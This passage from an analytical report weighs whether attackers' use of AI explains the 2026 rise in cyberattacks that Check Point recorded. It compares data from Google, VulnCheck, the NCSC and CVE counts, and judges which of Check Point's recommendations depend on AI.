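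The Greek business site Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported that the rise covered nearly all regions and sectors in June. It said Omer Dembinsky, a data research manager at Check Point Research, called the rise a general restart of malicious activity rather than an isolated flare-up. By October, attacks on every sector that Check Point tracks had increased by at least 10% in a year.

Ransomware rose at about the same time. Gangs named an average of around 672 victims a month in the first half of 2026 and 964 in July, according to IT-Online's *Ransomware attacks double as cyberthreats continue to rise* (2026). The July total includes 97 from DeadLock, the group that listed a batch of apparently old cases. Without those, it would still be 867, 29% above the earlier average, and a change in Check Point's products can't explain that rise.

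AI could plausibly explain a rise at this point. When a software maker publishes a security fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions, find the flaw, and attack organizations that haven't installed the fix. AI can speed up that comparison and help write the attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Most of the growth came from flaws that were already public.

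In one of Google's cases, AI contributed to attacks without any attacker having to use it. A system called Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. One group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within a week.

The researchers said only that it was "possible" that attackers' use of AI tools was making it easier to turn published flaws into attacks. The headline of Greig (2026), in *Google*, contains the stronger claim that AI "fuels exploitation".

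By contrast, VulnCheck found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. VulnCheck counted nearly 500 exploited flaws of all ages in six months, while Google counted 141 in eight months, so they evidently use different criteria. VulnCheck's figures stop in June, just as Check Point's average began to climb.

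Some 2026 figures also count against the AI explanation. Check Point's average was 5% lower in March than a year earlier, and it fell 9% from September to October. Criminals surely did not stop using AI in those months, so other factors must move the average by at least that much. A new detection engine would also produce a rise across all sectors. Africa's fall in July was modest evidence against a new engine as the cause, but by October its average was 38% higher than a year earlier.

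AI probably contributed to the rise in the second half of 2026. That makes it somewhat more plausible that it contributed in earlier years, but the tools had improved so much by 2026 that their effect then is a poor guide to their effect in 2024.

### The doubling of recorded vulnerabilities

AI's effect is much clearer in the number of software flaws that people find. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, November 2026) reported that the year's total of CVEs, which are entries in the main public catalogue of such flaws, had passed 100,000. The French technology site Clubic, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026), reported that this was more than twice the 2025 total and that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

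Forecasters had expected fewer. In June the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association of security specialists, predicted about 66,000 CVEs (publicly catalogued security flaws) for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The forum too gave AI as the main reason, but added that cataloguers were entering old flaws and that there was more software.

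Defenders often find the flaws that get recorded, and a recorded flaw is not itself an attack. Mozilla used Anthropic's models to find and fix 271 bugs for a single version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its program for securing other organizations' software, and VulnCheck could confirm only one that attackers had exploited. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who did that count, thinks the leading models are for now more likely to help defenders than attackers.

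The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at 1.4%, but the number they exploit still doubles if the total doubles, for example from 700 of 50,000 to 1,400 of 100,000. However, the association found in June that the number of flaws needing urgent attention was flat, so the danger may have increased later, or by less than the percentage implies.

More recorded flaws could also raise Check Point's count even if attackers behaved the same way. Once a flaw is public, security companies can write a rule to detect attempts to exploit it, and traffic that previously raised no alarm starts to appear in the logs.

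### The NCSC's view in November 2026

The NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November 2026, found that AI makes attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute, and at greater scale", as ITPro quoted it. That largely agrees with Check Point. But none of the AI use the agency saw in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible, according to *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), a summary of the review by techUK, the trade association for British technology companies. The review attributes much of the danger to years of neglected security.

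At the launch, NCSC head Richard Horne spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. He was describing a future rise. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC helped with 337 incidents, down 21% from 429 the year before. It classed 80 as nationally significant, down from 204.

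That second fall is suspiciously steep. In April Horne had said that the number of such incidents was "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm' Driven by Tech Advances*. The agency may have changed its classification, so the drop from 204 to 80 is weak evidence that Britain became safer. Still, the British figures show no surge in serious incidents to match the rise in attempts that Check Point measured worldwide.

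The NCSC's emphasis on neglected security suggests patching as a remedy, but patching would not lower Check Point's average, since a firewall may still log attempts against patched systems.

### Which recommendations depend on AI

Check Point ends its press release with six recommendations, which it presents as a response to AI-driven threats. Most of them would be sensible even without those threats.

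| Recommendation | Whether it depends on attackers' use of AI |
|---|---|
| Reassess existing defenses for the AI era | Partly: a review is useful anyway, but AI makes it more urgent |
| Oversee employees' use of AI | No: the risk comes from what employees share |
| Protect email, browsers, collaboration tools and phone calls | No: criminals can deceive people on all of these without AI |
| List and secure routers, remote-access equipment and other connected devices | No: attackers exploit neglected devices with or without AI |
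| Put prevention first | Partly: it depends on fast attacks, which ordinary automation can also produce |
| Monitor office, cloud and other systems together | No: blind spots help any intruder |

The advice about connected devices has the best independent support. In VulnCheck's count, 68 of the nearly 500 exploited flaws, or about 14%, were in equipment at the edge of a network. Google found the same share for edge and security equipment in its own, smaller set.

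"Prevention first" depends more on the claim about AI. Van Rensburg told IT-Online that organizations should focus on preventing attacks instead of relying on detection and response. If an AI agent can break in and destroy a database within minutes, a security team that reads its alerts the next morning will be too late. But an intruder with a valid stolen password may get past preventive tools. Spending the whole budget on prevention would also leave no money for rehearsing for an attack and checking that backups work, both of which Sam Thornton of the British security company Bridewell recommended when ITPro interviewed him about the NCSC's review.

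The cause of the rise matters more for budgets than for the choice of defenses. If AI caused most of it, a company should expect attempts to keep growing as AI tools improve. If much of it came from better detection or a different mix of customers, a company could end up budgeting for a 70% increase in attacks that it won't experience.
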